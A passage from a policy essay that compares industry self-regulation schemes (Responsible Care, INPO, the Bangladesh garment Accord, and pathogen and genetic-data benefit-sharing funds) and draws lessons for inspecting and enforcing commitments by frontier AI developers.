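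Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A company with poor practices had a good reason to join, since it could use the Responsible Care name to reassure critics without changing much.

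### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested the scheme with government data on toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

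Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. After the scheme began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about saying that the scheme slowed members' progress, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

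The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. If the association had reported only its members' reductions, Responsible Care would probably have looked like a success. Wang and colleagues scored AI companies on their White House promises without a comparison group of this kind.

A later study of 3,278 plants, covering 1988 to 2001, did more to account for the kind of company that joins. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of decline.

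The results for accidents differ from those for pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Another statistical method gave a much smaller reduction, of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. One possible explanation for the difference from pollution is that companies followed the parts of the codes that already served their interests, since an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

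### What outside certification changed

In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies, but these were not audits. In 2002 it approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005. Members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years.

There is little evidence that third-party certification helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' and non-members' emissions before and after certification was introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents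 at 1,136 plants over the same years. A 2013 draft of the pollution study had reported an improvement, but the published version did not.

Accidents are so rare that the second study could have missed a real improvement. An earlier version of that study with a larger sample, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), counted about 55 accidents at 445 member plants in sixteen years, or three to four a year. If certification had prevented one accident each year, the drop would have been hard to distinguish from chance. This explanation is weaker for pollution, which plants report every year.

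A more likely reason for the poor results is that the auditors certified management practices rather than emissions, so a company could have excellent procedures on paper and still emit as much as before. The audits in the White House accord have a similar weakness. Certification also did little to increase the penalty for poor performance. Li and colleagues report that, as of 2014, the association had still never expelled a member for failing to comply.

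In *New Report Finds Chemical Industry Is “Blowing Smoke”* (2015), the Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, named seven Responsible Care companies whose plants had multiple serious violations of safety and environmental rules. Six of the companies had seats on the association's board. This suggests that a certificate was a poor guide to which companies were safe, though it doesn't show that certification failed, because there is no comparison with non-members.

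### How INPO inspects a plant

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months later, and every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

The most detailed description of the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry after the 2010 spill. INPO then inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. One third were permanent inspectors, one third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying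 the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more writing their report. They also watched the operators handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they encouraged people to tick boxes.

INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor. It now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

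### Ratings and insurance premiums

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives of all the member companies in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

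The public never sees INPO's grades. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, and it lets executives discuss a weak plant without frightening its neighbours. But it also forces outsiders to trust INPO's judgement.

The grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to members' plants, is allowed to read the ratings at INPO's office and charges well-rated sites less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would get equally good oversight, and none has tried. INPO can suspend an unresponsive member, which would make insurance harder to get. By 2007 it had never needed to, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

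Insurance makes the threat of punishment more credible than in most of the agreements Barrett studied, where punishing a cheat also hurts the punisher. An insurer protects its own money when it raises the premium on a dangerous plant or refuses to cover it.

### Peach Bottom

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The company failed to correct the problems, and in March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because its operators were sleeping on duty.

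In January 1988 INPO's president wrote directly to Philadelphia Electric's board, blaming the company's senior executives for the plant's problems. The chairman and the president soon left. The oil spill commission credits INPO with helping to force them out and calls the episode a formative moment in INPO's authority over the industry.

INPO, an industry body, removed the leaders of one of its own member companies, which Responsible Care never came close to doing. But INPO had been complaining for more than two years when the NRC closed the plant, and the company had kept running it. The board found private criticism much harder to ignore once the plant was earning nothing.

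INPO has also used the regulator more directly. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

### The nuclear industry's safety record

INPO's 2007 report gives these figures for American plants.

| Indicator | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | Above 91% |
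| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant each year | 6 | None at most plants |
| Workers' total radiation dose | High | About one seventh of the 1980s level |
| Rate of industrial accidents | High | About one seventh of the 1980s level |

It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, unlike in the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Camacho mentions 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to it. Without a comparison group, any such estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

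Companies also had a commercial reason to improve. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. At the 2010 budget of roughly $1 million per reactor, INPO would pay for itself if it prevented one shutdown per reactor every ten years. This estimate leaves out the cost of fixing what the inspectors find, but it suggests that members were less tempted to free ride than the companies in the six-developer game.

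Good everyday figures can also hide a rare and serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. INPO had been inspecting American plants for about two decades by then. In its report, INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, and every American nuclear station had to act on the recommendations.

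### Why the outcomes differ

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies | Every operator, 26 companies in 2010 |
| What one member's accident costs the others | Public trust, and perhaps stricter rules | The same, plus a share of the compensation |
| Inspection | Companies assess themselves | A team of about 20 visits every two years |
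| Outside power to punish | None connected to the codes | A regulator that can close plants, and an insurer |

Chemical companies also suffered from one another's accidents, so shared damage can't explain the difference by itself. But nuclear companies are more exposed to one another's accidents. Three Mile Island helped stop the American industry from expanding for three decades. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires reactor owners to help pay for a major accident at anyone else's plant. The blogger Devanney argues that this made them one another's insurers and created a "suicide pact".

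Peer pressure is easier in a small group. Twenty-six chief executives can all know whose plant is the worst, which embarrasses that executive every November. King and Lenox add that regulation limited competition between the nuclear companies, so they lost less by sharing what they knew.

The certification results suggest that inspection achieves little if nothing happens to companies that perform badly. Before certification began, King and Lenox had already suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and don't compete with it. Two industries are too few to show how much each condition contributed.

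INPO also stays out of lobbying, whereas the chemical association's original purpose was to protect its members from harmful regulation. In the oil industry, the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and lobbied against stricter regulation, and the oil spill commission found that combining these jobs had damaged the standards. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet.

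INPO may not be able to keep its universal membership as new companies enter the industry. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Others told Camacho that they might take part later, and one hoped to join within the year. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to reduce its own inspections, partly because its chair considers the industry's safety culture strong. If companies listen to INPO partly because they fear the NRC, fewer inspections could weaken INPO as well as the NRC.

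### Which conditions hold for frontier developers

Frontier developers are few enough for peer pressure to work. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and their chief executives already follow one another closely.

AI developers share less of the damage from an accident than reactor owners do. Despite the Hugging Face break-in, investors valued OpenAI almost 50 per cent more highly in November 2026 than in March. Some harm spreads, as the FTC's investigation covers Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But customers who lose confidence in one AI company can switch to another, so a rival's accident may bring a developer new business. This was rarely true for electricity companies with their own territories.

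Good inspections would be harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear power. INPO borrows engineers from other operators, but an AI developer would not want a competitor's engineers studying how it trains its models. An inspection body would need its own experts, at salaries close to what the developers pay. Those experts would also lack the broad agreement that reactor engineers have about what safe operation looks like, and current tests cannot certify an AI model as safe.

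Frontier developers have no equivalent of the NRC. No American agency licenses their models, and the planned AI standards body has no government backing. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June were not based on an agreed standard, so excellent inspection results would not have assured a developer of better treatment.

A mutual insurer might supply some of the missing pressure. If six developers formed one and shared losses equally, an accident that caused $6 billion of damage would cost each of them $1 billion, so they would all have reason to watch the most careless member and charge it more. They would probably join only if a law or their large customers required the insurance, since the safest developers would otherwise be paying for the riskiest. The insurer would also need to cap its payouts, and it would have no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeded the cap.

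## The Bangladesh factory safety accord

In May 2013 clothing brands and trade unions signed a five-year contract to make Bangladesh's garment factories safer. Joining was voluntary, but the unions could take a member brand to arbitration if it broke its promises. Neither Responsible Care nor INPO gave anyone outside the industry that power.

### Rana Plaza and the audits before it

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. It had a permit for commercial use, but someone had illegally altered it to hold more factories. According to *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024), accidents in Bangladesh's garment industry had killed at least 128 people and injured 1,866 in the previous year.

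Western brands had relied on voluntary codes of conduct and private audits for more than two decades, as Anner (2018) describes in *Binding Power*. Many companies that bought from Rana Plaza had audited it in the months before the collapse, according to Intengine's *Bangladesh Accord Member*, but the audits did not lead anyone to correct the dangers. A brand typically chose its own auditors, kept their reports private and could keep buying from a factory regardless of what they found. It also had little reason to pay for repairs alone, because a safer factory would benefit every other brand that bought there.

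Labour groups had proposed a binding agreement before the disaster. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo signed a version in 2012, but it reportedly needed four companies to take effect. Gap negotiated for months, then refused to sign. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour-rights groups, says Gap chose to keep monitoring its own suppliers, with no role for unions and no commitment to pay prices that would make repairs affordable. The threshold protected PVH and Tchibo from having to act alone, but it also meant that the 2012 agreement led to no inspections.

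The 2013 contract had no minimum number of signatories. More than a thousand deaths had given brands a strong reason to sign even if their competitors did not, and more than 200 eventually joined.

### What the brands signed

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is only seven pages long. These are its main duties.

| Subject | What the contract required |
|---|---|
| Inspections | An independent chief inspector has every factory examined, if possible within two years, and publishes each report within about six weeks |
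| Repairs | Brands make their suppliers complete the repairs by fixed deadlines |
| Paying for repairs | Brands agree prices that make the repairs affordable, or help with loans, investment or direct payments |
| Refusal | Brands warn a supplier that refuses to take part, then stop buying from it |
| Orders | Brands keep buying similar volumes from their main suppliers for two years, if this is commercially viable and the factory complies |
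| Workers | Suppliers keep paying workers for up to six months if repairs close a factory, and let them refuse work they reasonably think unsafe |
| Running costs | Each brand pays in proportion to its production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year |
| Disputes | A committee decides first, and either side can then go to binding arbitration |

The committee had three seats for unions, three for brands and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. It appointed the chief inspector but could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports. This was a large change from private audits. For many factories, an Accord inspection would be the first visit by a qualified safety expert, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020).

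Factories had a strong reason to act on the inspectors' findings because brands had to stop buying from those that refused to make repairs. Suppose a factory earns $500,000 a year, spread evenly across its sales, and needs repairs costing $400,000. If one brand that buys 10 per cent of its output leaves, the factory loses $50,000 a year, and its losses take eight years to match the cost of the repairs. If brands that buy 60 per cent leave together, it loses $300,000 a year, and its losses match that cost in sixteen months.

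The promise to make repairs affordable was much vaguer because the contract did not say what share of the cost a brand had to pay. Factories paid for most of the repairs themselves while buyers pressed them for lower prices, according to an early version of *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020).

### Two cases at The Hague

IndustriALL and UNI, the two global union federations that had signed the contract, brought cases against two brands in July and October 2016. They alleged that each brand had failed to make its suppliers finish repairs on time or to make the repairs affordable. Among other things, they asked for money to be set aside for repairs and for hazard pay for the workers.

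The committee had already considered both complaints and failed to agree. In the second case, the three union members found that the complaint had merit, but the three brand members disagreed. The brands then argued that the arbitrators could not hear either case because the contract allowed appeals against committee decisions, and a committee without a majority had not made a decision.

The arbitrators rejected this argument in September 2017. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), they noted that the contract did not prescribe what a decision must contain and gave the committee only 21 days, which hardly suggested a long written judgment. The committee had also investigated each complaint and recorded the outcome in writing. If the brands had won this point, their three members could have blocked any future case by voting together.

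The arbitration clause also did not specify who would appoint the presiding arbitrator if the parties disagreed, where the arbitration would have its legal seat, or which country's law applied. The two brands agreed to fill most of these gaps, though they wanted Bangladeshi law and the unions wanted Dutch law (Levine and Ambast, *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2020). A less cooperative brand could have caused long delays. The next version of the contract, which took effect in 2018, specified Dutch law and arbitration in The Hague.

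The brands also wanted to keep the existence of the cases secret, while the unions wanted to publish almost everything. According to the court's press release, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2017), the arbitrators compromised by publishing basic information and edited documents without the brands' names. The contract also kept the links between particular brands and factories confidential. Secrecy may have made the cases easier to settle, but it also kept shoppers and investors from punishing either brand.

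Both cases were settled before the arbitrators ruled on whether the brands had broken the contract. The first was settled in December 2017, on terms that Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings* describes as confidential. In the second, settled a month later, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for the unions' work in supply chains, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018).

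Divided equally among 150 factories, $2 million is about $13,000 each, which would pay for little rebuilding. But the case seems to have changed behaviour before any money arrived. When the unions filed it, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished its repairs. A year later, one supplier's repairs had gone from about 50 per cent complete to more than 90, though many others were still near 50.

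Arbitration was slow and expensive for the unions. Appointing all three arbitrators took almost seven months from the first filing. The unions had to deposit €150,000 for the two cases, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018), and they depended on free representation from an American law firm. The cases also settled without a ruling on what "financially feasible" repairs meant, so the next brand accused of paying too little could dispute the same point again.

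### What happened in the factories

By January 2018, inspectors had examined more than 1,800 factories and found over 118,500 fire, electrical and structural hazards. The contract covered about 2.5 million workers. IndustriALL reported that factories had fixed 83 per cent of the hazards found in the first round of inspections, and the Clean Clothes Campaign later put the figure at 89 per cent. But only 500 factories had completed at least 90 per cent of their repairs by January 2018, four months before the first contract expired.

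Many factories were outside the Accord. In March 2017 the Accord and a rival American scheme together covered 2,256 factories with 3.2 million workers, according to NYU Stern (2017), a New York business school. That was about 63 per cent of the workers in factories producing for export, but less than a third of the factories. The factories left out included many small subcontractors, and a brand may not know that they are making its clothes.

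Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour survey to measure whether workers were better off, which repair counts do not show. They compared changes in garment workers' conditions after the collapse with changes for other workers, and tested whether the difference was larger in the districts that contain most export factories. They estimate that working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect, and that wages rose by about 10 per cent.

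The wage result depends on the method. The 2020 version used the same survey but compared garment workers with a weighted mix of other industries. It found that women's wages rose by 20 per cent in 2013 but were 25 per cent lower than expected by 2016. Both versions found better working conditions, but neither can isolate the Accord's effect, because the government raised the garment industry's minimum wage in the same period and buyers became more reluctant to use subcontractors.

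### A rival without union enforcement

Mostly American companies, including Walmart, Costco and Target, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in 2013. Like the Accord, it inspected factories and required repairs, but it gave unions no seat from which they could bring a case, and its members made weaker financial commitments.

The Alliance's published results were no worse than the Accord's. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had corrected 93 per cent of the faults found and that 428 had finished their original repair plans (New Age, *Alliance announces end of its tenure*, 2018). It had also cut off 178 factories for making too little progress.

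These figures do not prove that the two schemes were equally good. If eight factories finish everything and two finish half, the average is 90 per cent, but dropping the slow two raises it to 100. Some factories supplied members of both schemes, so the Accord's inspectors may have improved the Alliance's results. The Alliance also had a reason to keep up with a competitor that published its inspection reports.

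Better evidence comes from an experiment that Boudreau ran with the Alliance, which partly funded it. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many barely functioned. The Alliance enforced the law immediately at a randomly chosen half of 84 factories and later at the rest. Enforcement consisted of some training and six months of close monitoring.

After a few months, compliance with the law was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the first group, and a measure of physical safety was 0.16 higher. Both effects are small. Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or productivity. At the final visit, 9 to 10 months after the start, the improvement in compliance remained, but the improvement in physical safety was no longer statistically significant. Badly managed factories did not improve, so pressure from buyers may achieve little where managers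 don't know how to respond.

So brands can evidently improve their suppliers' safety without giving unions the right to sue. That right matters more when a brand neglects its own duties, as the unions alleged in the two arbitration cases. If an Alliance member did so, no outside party had a contract to enforce against it. The Alliance's members also ended their joint scheme after five years and planned to hire a local company to monitor their factories, while the Accord's brands renewed their contract with the unions.

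### The successor agreements

The 2018 contract was meant to last until a national regulator could take over, or until May 2021 at the latest. According to IndustriALL, an earlier handover required the unanimous agreement of a committee of brands, unions, factory owners, the ILO and the government. In June 2020 a new Bangladeshi body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, took over inspections. Brands, unions and factory owners share control of its board, so the owners now help to run the body that inspects their factories.

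Brands could remain bound by their obligations after the handover. In 2021 brands and unions signed an international agreement that kept binding arbitration and allowed the scheme to expand to other countries. The scheme started work in Pakistan in 2023, and the International Accord published its first list of suppliers there that August. By March 2024 brands were meeting their suppliers in Lahore and Karachi. Another version of the international agreement took effect in November 2023, and 102 brands had signed its Bangladesh agreement by January 2024, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

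Each new agreement needs new signatures, so a brand that finds its duties too expensive can leave when the old one expires. A fixed-term contract therefore prevents the kind of sudden retreat that ended Anthropic's pause pledge, but only until it expires.

### Who could enforce an AI contract

The Accord relied on buyers that together bought too much of a factory's output for the factory to replace them easily. Inspectors could enter the buildings and see hazards such as a cracked column or a missing fire door. The unions had signed the contract, so they had legal standing to bring a case.

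An AI version of the accord could treat developers as either the factories or the brands. If developers were the factories, large customers would promise to buy only from those that accept inspections and fix what the inspectors find. Governments and big banks might have some influence, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users can lose many individual customers without serious harm. Cloud companies could apply more pressure by refusing to supply computing power, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon either develop frontier models or own stakes in companies that do.

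In the second arrangement, the developers themselves would sign, and another party would need the right to take them to arbitration. Several groups could fill that role, but none is as well placed as the garment unions.

- **Employees** know the most about what happens inside a company, and a union or staff association could represent them without naming the person who complained. But few AI researchers belong to unions, and many own shares that would lose value if a case delayed a model.
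- A government could sign as a party, which would let it enforce the contract without a new law. It might also drop a case for political reasons, as the FTC's reversal on Rytr suggests.
- Rival developers have the money and expertise to bring a case, but each might suspect the other of using safety to slow down a competitor. They could also agree not to sue each other.
- **An independent non-profit** could act for the public, who would suffer much of the harm from an accident but cannot all sign a contract. It would need its own lawyers, access to inspection reports and enough money to lose a case.

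The non-profit looks most promising, particularly if employees could report problems to it confidentially. Developers would have to pay several years of its budget in advance, so that none could stop a case by withholding money. An organisation that also tests models would be a poor choice, because it might avoid suing a company whose permission it needs for its next test.

Arbitration would also have to be much faster than it was for the garment unions, because a developer can release a new model in less time than it took to appoint the three arbitrators. An AI contract would need to name arbitrators in advance and give them the power to suspend a release within days while they hear the case.

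## Sharing the benefits of viruses and genetic data

For more than thirty years, governments have tried to make companies share what they earn from viruses, seeds and genetic information. Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, each country controls the genetic resources on its territory and should receive a fair share of the gains from them. This has been difficult to put into practice. A scheme for flu viruses has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, but a newer one for genetic data has raised only a tiny fraction of that.

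### Indonesia's refusal in 2007

Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples, which they get through a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) has run since 1952. National laboratories send viruses from patients to a few specialist centres. The centres turn the most important ones into strains that suit vaccine production and pass these strains to manufacturers. For decades the manufacturers owed nothing in return, and a country that sent a virus had no assurance that it could buy the vaccine.

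By early 2007 Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. After its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, Indonesia stopped sending samples. She objected that poor countries were giving away viruses and could not then afford the vaccines. Other governments replied that holding back samples could delay the detection of a pandemic, which would endanger Indonesians too.

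The refusal gave Indonesia bargaining power because nobody else could supply the viruses then infecting its people. A country with no cases could have made the same complaint but would have had no viruses to withhold. After four years of negotiation, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

### Contracts in return for flu samples

The framework is a resolution rather than a treaty, so it binds companies only through a standard contract. Laboratories in the network may not give a potential pandemic virus to anyone outside it until the recipient has signed this contract with the WHO. A vaccine manufacturer must choose at least two commitments from a list, which includes donating a share of the vaccine it produces during a pandemic (normally 10 per cent), reserving a similar share for the WHO at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to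 manufacturers in developing countries. Universities sign a less demanding version of the contract.

Companies that use the network also make annual contributions, which should total $28 million, about half of what the network cost to run in 2010. Each company's share depends on its sales of flu products. The WHO keeps 10 per cent for administration and divides the rest 70 to 30 between preparing for a pandemic and responding to one. In a year when every company pays, that provides $2.8 million for administration, about $17.6 million for preparation, such as training laboratories, and about $7.6 million for response.

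Companies have paid well over $250 million since 2012. By the end of the 2010s, the WHO had signed contracts with about a dozen makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs, and expected them to provide roughly 400 million doses of vaccine in a pandemic. If each person needed two doses, that would protect 200 million people, or about 2.5 per cent of the world's population.

No flu pandemic has tested these contracts. They promise a share of future production, not of an existing stockpile, and a government could block exports from a factory on its territory. During the 2009 flu pandemic, which predated the framework, Australia made its domestic manufacturer meet Australian needs before sending vaccine to the United States.

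The contract covers physical samples but not genetic sequences, the written-out code of a virus. In 2013 Chinese scientists published the sequences of a new bird flu virus, H7N9. Researchers working with the drug company Novartis built the genes they needed from the published code within days, before any sample reached them. A company that works only from published sequences may never need to sign the contract.

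### How seed companies avoided paying

Plant breeders need genes from many countries, for instance to make wheat resistant to a new disease. Under the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which took effect in 2004, gene banks supply samples of 64 crops and forage plants at little or no cost. Since 2006, each recipient has signed a standard contract that may later require it to pay into a fund for farmers in developing countries.

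Under the main payment rule, a company must pay if it sells a product containing the material and prevents others from using that product for further research and breeding, usually with a patent. It owes 1.1 per cent of the product's sales after a 30 per cent deduction, or 0.77 per cent of total sales. A company that sold $10 million of a patented wheat variety in a year would owe $77,000. If it left other breeders free to use the variety, payment would be voluntary.

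Gene banks have sent out millions of samples under these contracts, but the first sizeable payment from a company's seed sales arrived only in 2018. Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable seed company, paid $119,083 for ten varieties. At a rate of 0.77 per cent, that implies about $15 million of sales. By the end of the 2010s, companies had paid a few hundred thousand dollars at most under the contracts, and governments had supplied most of the fund's money.

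Some of the delay was unavoidable, because breeding a new variety can take ten years or more. But companies also had several legal ways to avoid paying.

- They could protect a variety with plant breeders' rights instead of a patent. These rights stop competitors from selling the same seed but let them breed from it, so no payment is due.
- Large seed companies have their own collections, which include material they acquired before the contracts existed. They could also buy from suppliers outside the treaty's system.
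- A breeder can increasingly use a published gene sequence without ordering the seed.

The contract also lets a company pay 0.5 per cent of its sales of a whole crop for ten years, whether or not each variety contains a sample from the system, but few companies chose this option. It would be simpler to check, but a company that expected to owe nothing under the main rule had no reason to choose it. Governments began negotiating a broader subscription system in 2013, and the talks collapsed in 2019 but later resumed. Norway avoided the need to trace samples by paying the fund an amount equal to 0.1 per cent of its national seed sales.

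The windfall clause for AI companies also delays payment until a product has succeeded, which would give a company years to find ways to owe less.

### The Cali Fund's voluntary formula

The rules on physical samples left a growing gap. Once a scientist has sequenced a plant's DNA and put the result in a public database, a company can use the data without handling the plant or asking the country it came from. In 2024, members of the biodiversity convention met in Cali, Colombia, and agreed to create a fund to collect money from companies that use such data. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025.

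The founding decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), covers companies that exceed two of three limits, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Those that benefit from genetic data "should" pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. The sectors listed include drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding and artificial intelligence. At least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities.

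A drug company with annual revenue of $40 billion and a profit of $8 billion would owe $80 million on the profit basis but only $40 million on the revenue basis. Any company whose profit is more than a tenth of its revenue pays less on the revenue basis. The decision does not specify who chooses the basis. If companies do, one that makes a loss could choose profits and pay nothing.

The limits apply to what Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI* calls "total assets and sales", including parts of the business unrelated to genetics. This matters most for a company like Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising. Its AlphaFold system learned to predict protein shapes partly from public sequence databases. If AlphaFold brought Alphabet within the rules, the company would owe about $400 million a year, based on its 2025 revenue of about $400 billion. Whether the rules would apply is unclear,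 because governments have not agreed whether protein sequences count.

### Expected and actual receipts

The fund's designers mentioned $1 billion a year as a possibility. Makowska-Curran (2026), in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, identified 21,690 eligible companies, which would pay $3.6 billion a year if they all took part. The paper lowered this estimate to $929 million because many companies would probably be reluctant.

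The hope was that the fund would collect $1 billion a year. It received $1,000 in 2025, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). By 10 November 2026 the total had reached $10,588, all from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026).

TierraViva AI (2025), a British start-up that uses public sequence data, was the first contributor. It explained in a letter that it was too small to meet the formula's threshold but wanted to show its support. None of the 15 largest drug companies has paid. They made about $161 billion in profit in 2025 and could have paid about $756 million, according to an analysis described in Mediafax's *Un fond mondial trebuia să strângă un miliard de dolari* (2026). That estimate must rest mostly on revenue, since 1 per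 cent of their profits would be $1.6 billion.

The shortage of money has also slowed the Cali Fund's own operations, which contributions are supposed to finance. The fund could not set up a permanent secretariat in 2025 and relied on borrowed staff, according to its *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026).

### Why companies have held back

In The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI says that companies that pay into the fund compete with companies that can use the same data without paying. The fund's founding decision invites governments to give companies a reason to contribute, but Pakhi Das, an adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet, says no country has passed or is debating a law that would do so.

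In return for a year's contribution to the fund, a company gets a certificate that it has shared its benefits fairly. But it may still have to pay Brazil, India and South Africa, which have their own benefit-sharing laws. Some governments, including Britain, Chile and Germany, are promoting a "pay once, comply everywhere" principle, according to Mondaq. If enough countries adopted it, the certificate would become an excludable benefit, because only companies that paid would be safe from national claims.

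The drug industry also objects to the formula. Guilherme Cintra of its international federation argues that many medicines do not depend on digital genetic data, so a charge on a company's total revenue could be disproportionate. The Alphabet example suggests he has a point. But charging only for products that used the data would require tracing the data through years of research, and companies would have an incentive to hide its use, as they had under the seed treaty.

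Tracing would be very hard with the current databases. The three main databases share their contents, allow anonymous access and record 34 million downloads a year. Only 16 per cent of their sequences include a country of origin. Makowska-Curran found that dividing the money according to recorded origin would send nearly half of it to wealthy countries with large research sectors and only 6 per cent to African states.

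Astrid Schomaker, who heads the biodiversity convention's secretariat, called the receipts disappointing but not surprising. She said companies need time to get used to a new fund and trust it, according to El Espectador's *COP17*. Other voluntary schemes have also started slowly, but this fund is so far below its target that time alone seems unlikely to help.

Governments had planned to settle the contribution rates and the formula for distributing the money at their October 2026 summit in Yerevan. According to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*, they confirmed the recommended rates but left other rules unfinished. Asianet Newsable reports that even the method of calculating contributions is still undecided. According to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), the next summit will be in Quito in 2028, so companies could wait two more years to know for certain what they owe.

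### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply. In May 2025, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which would extend the bargain over flu viruses to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would quickly share samples and sequences, and manufacturers would share the resulting products.

In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO "rapid access targeting 20%" of its production of relevant vaccines, drugs and tests. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article critical of the treaty, quotes this wording. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. A company that made a billion doses would set aside about 200 million, at least 100 million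 of them free.

Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, including which manufacturers count as participating. The main dispute is whether a company must accept a contract before it can see a pathogen's genetic sequence. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want anonymous access. Its account favours the developing countries, which fear having to share their data without any guarantee of receiving vaccines.

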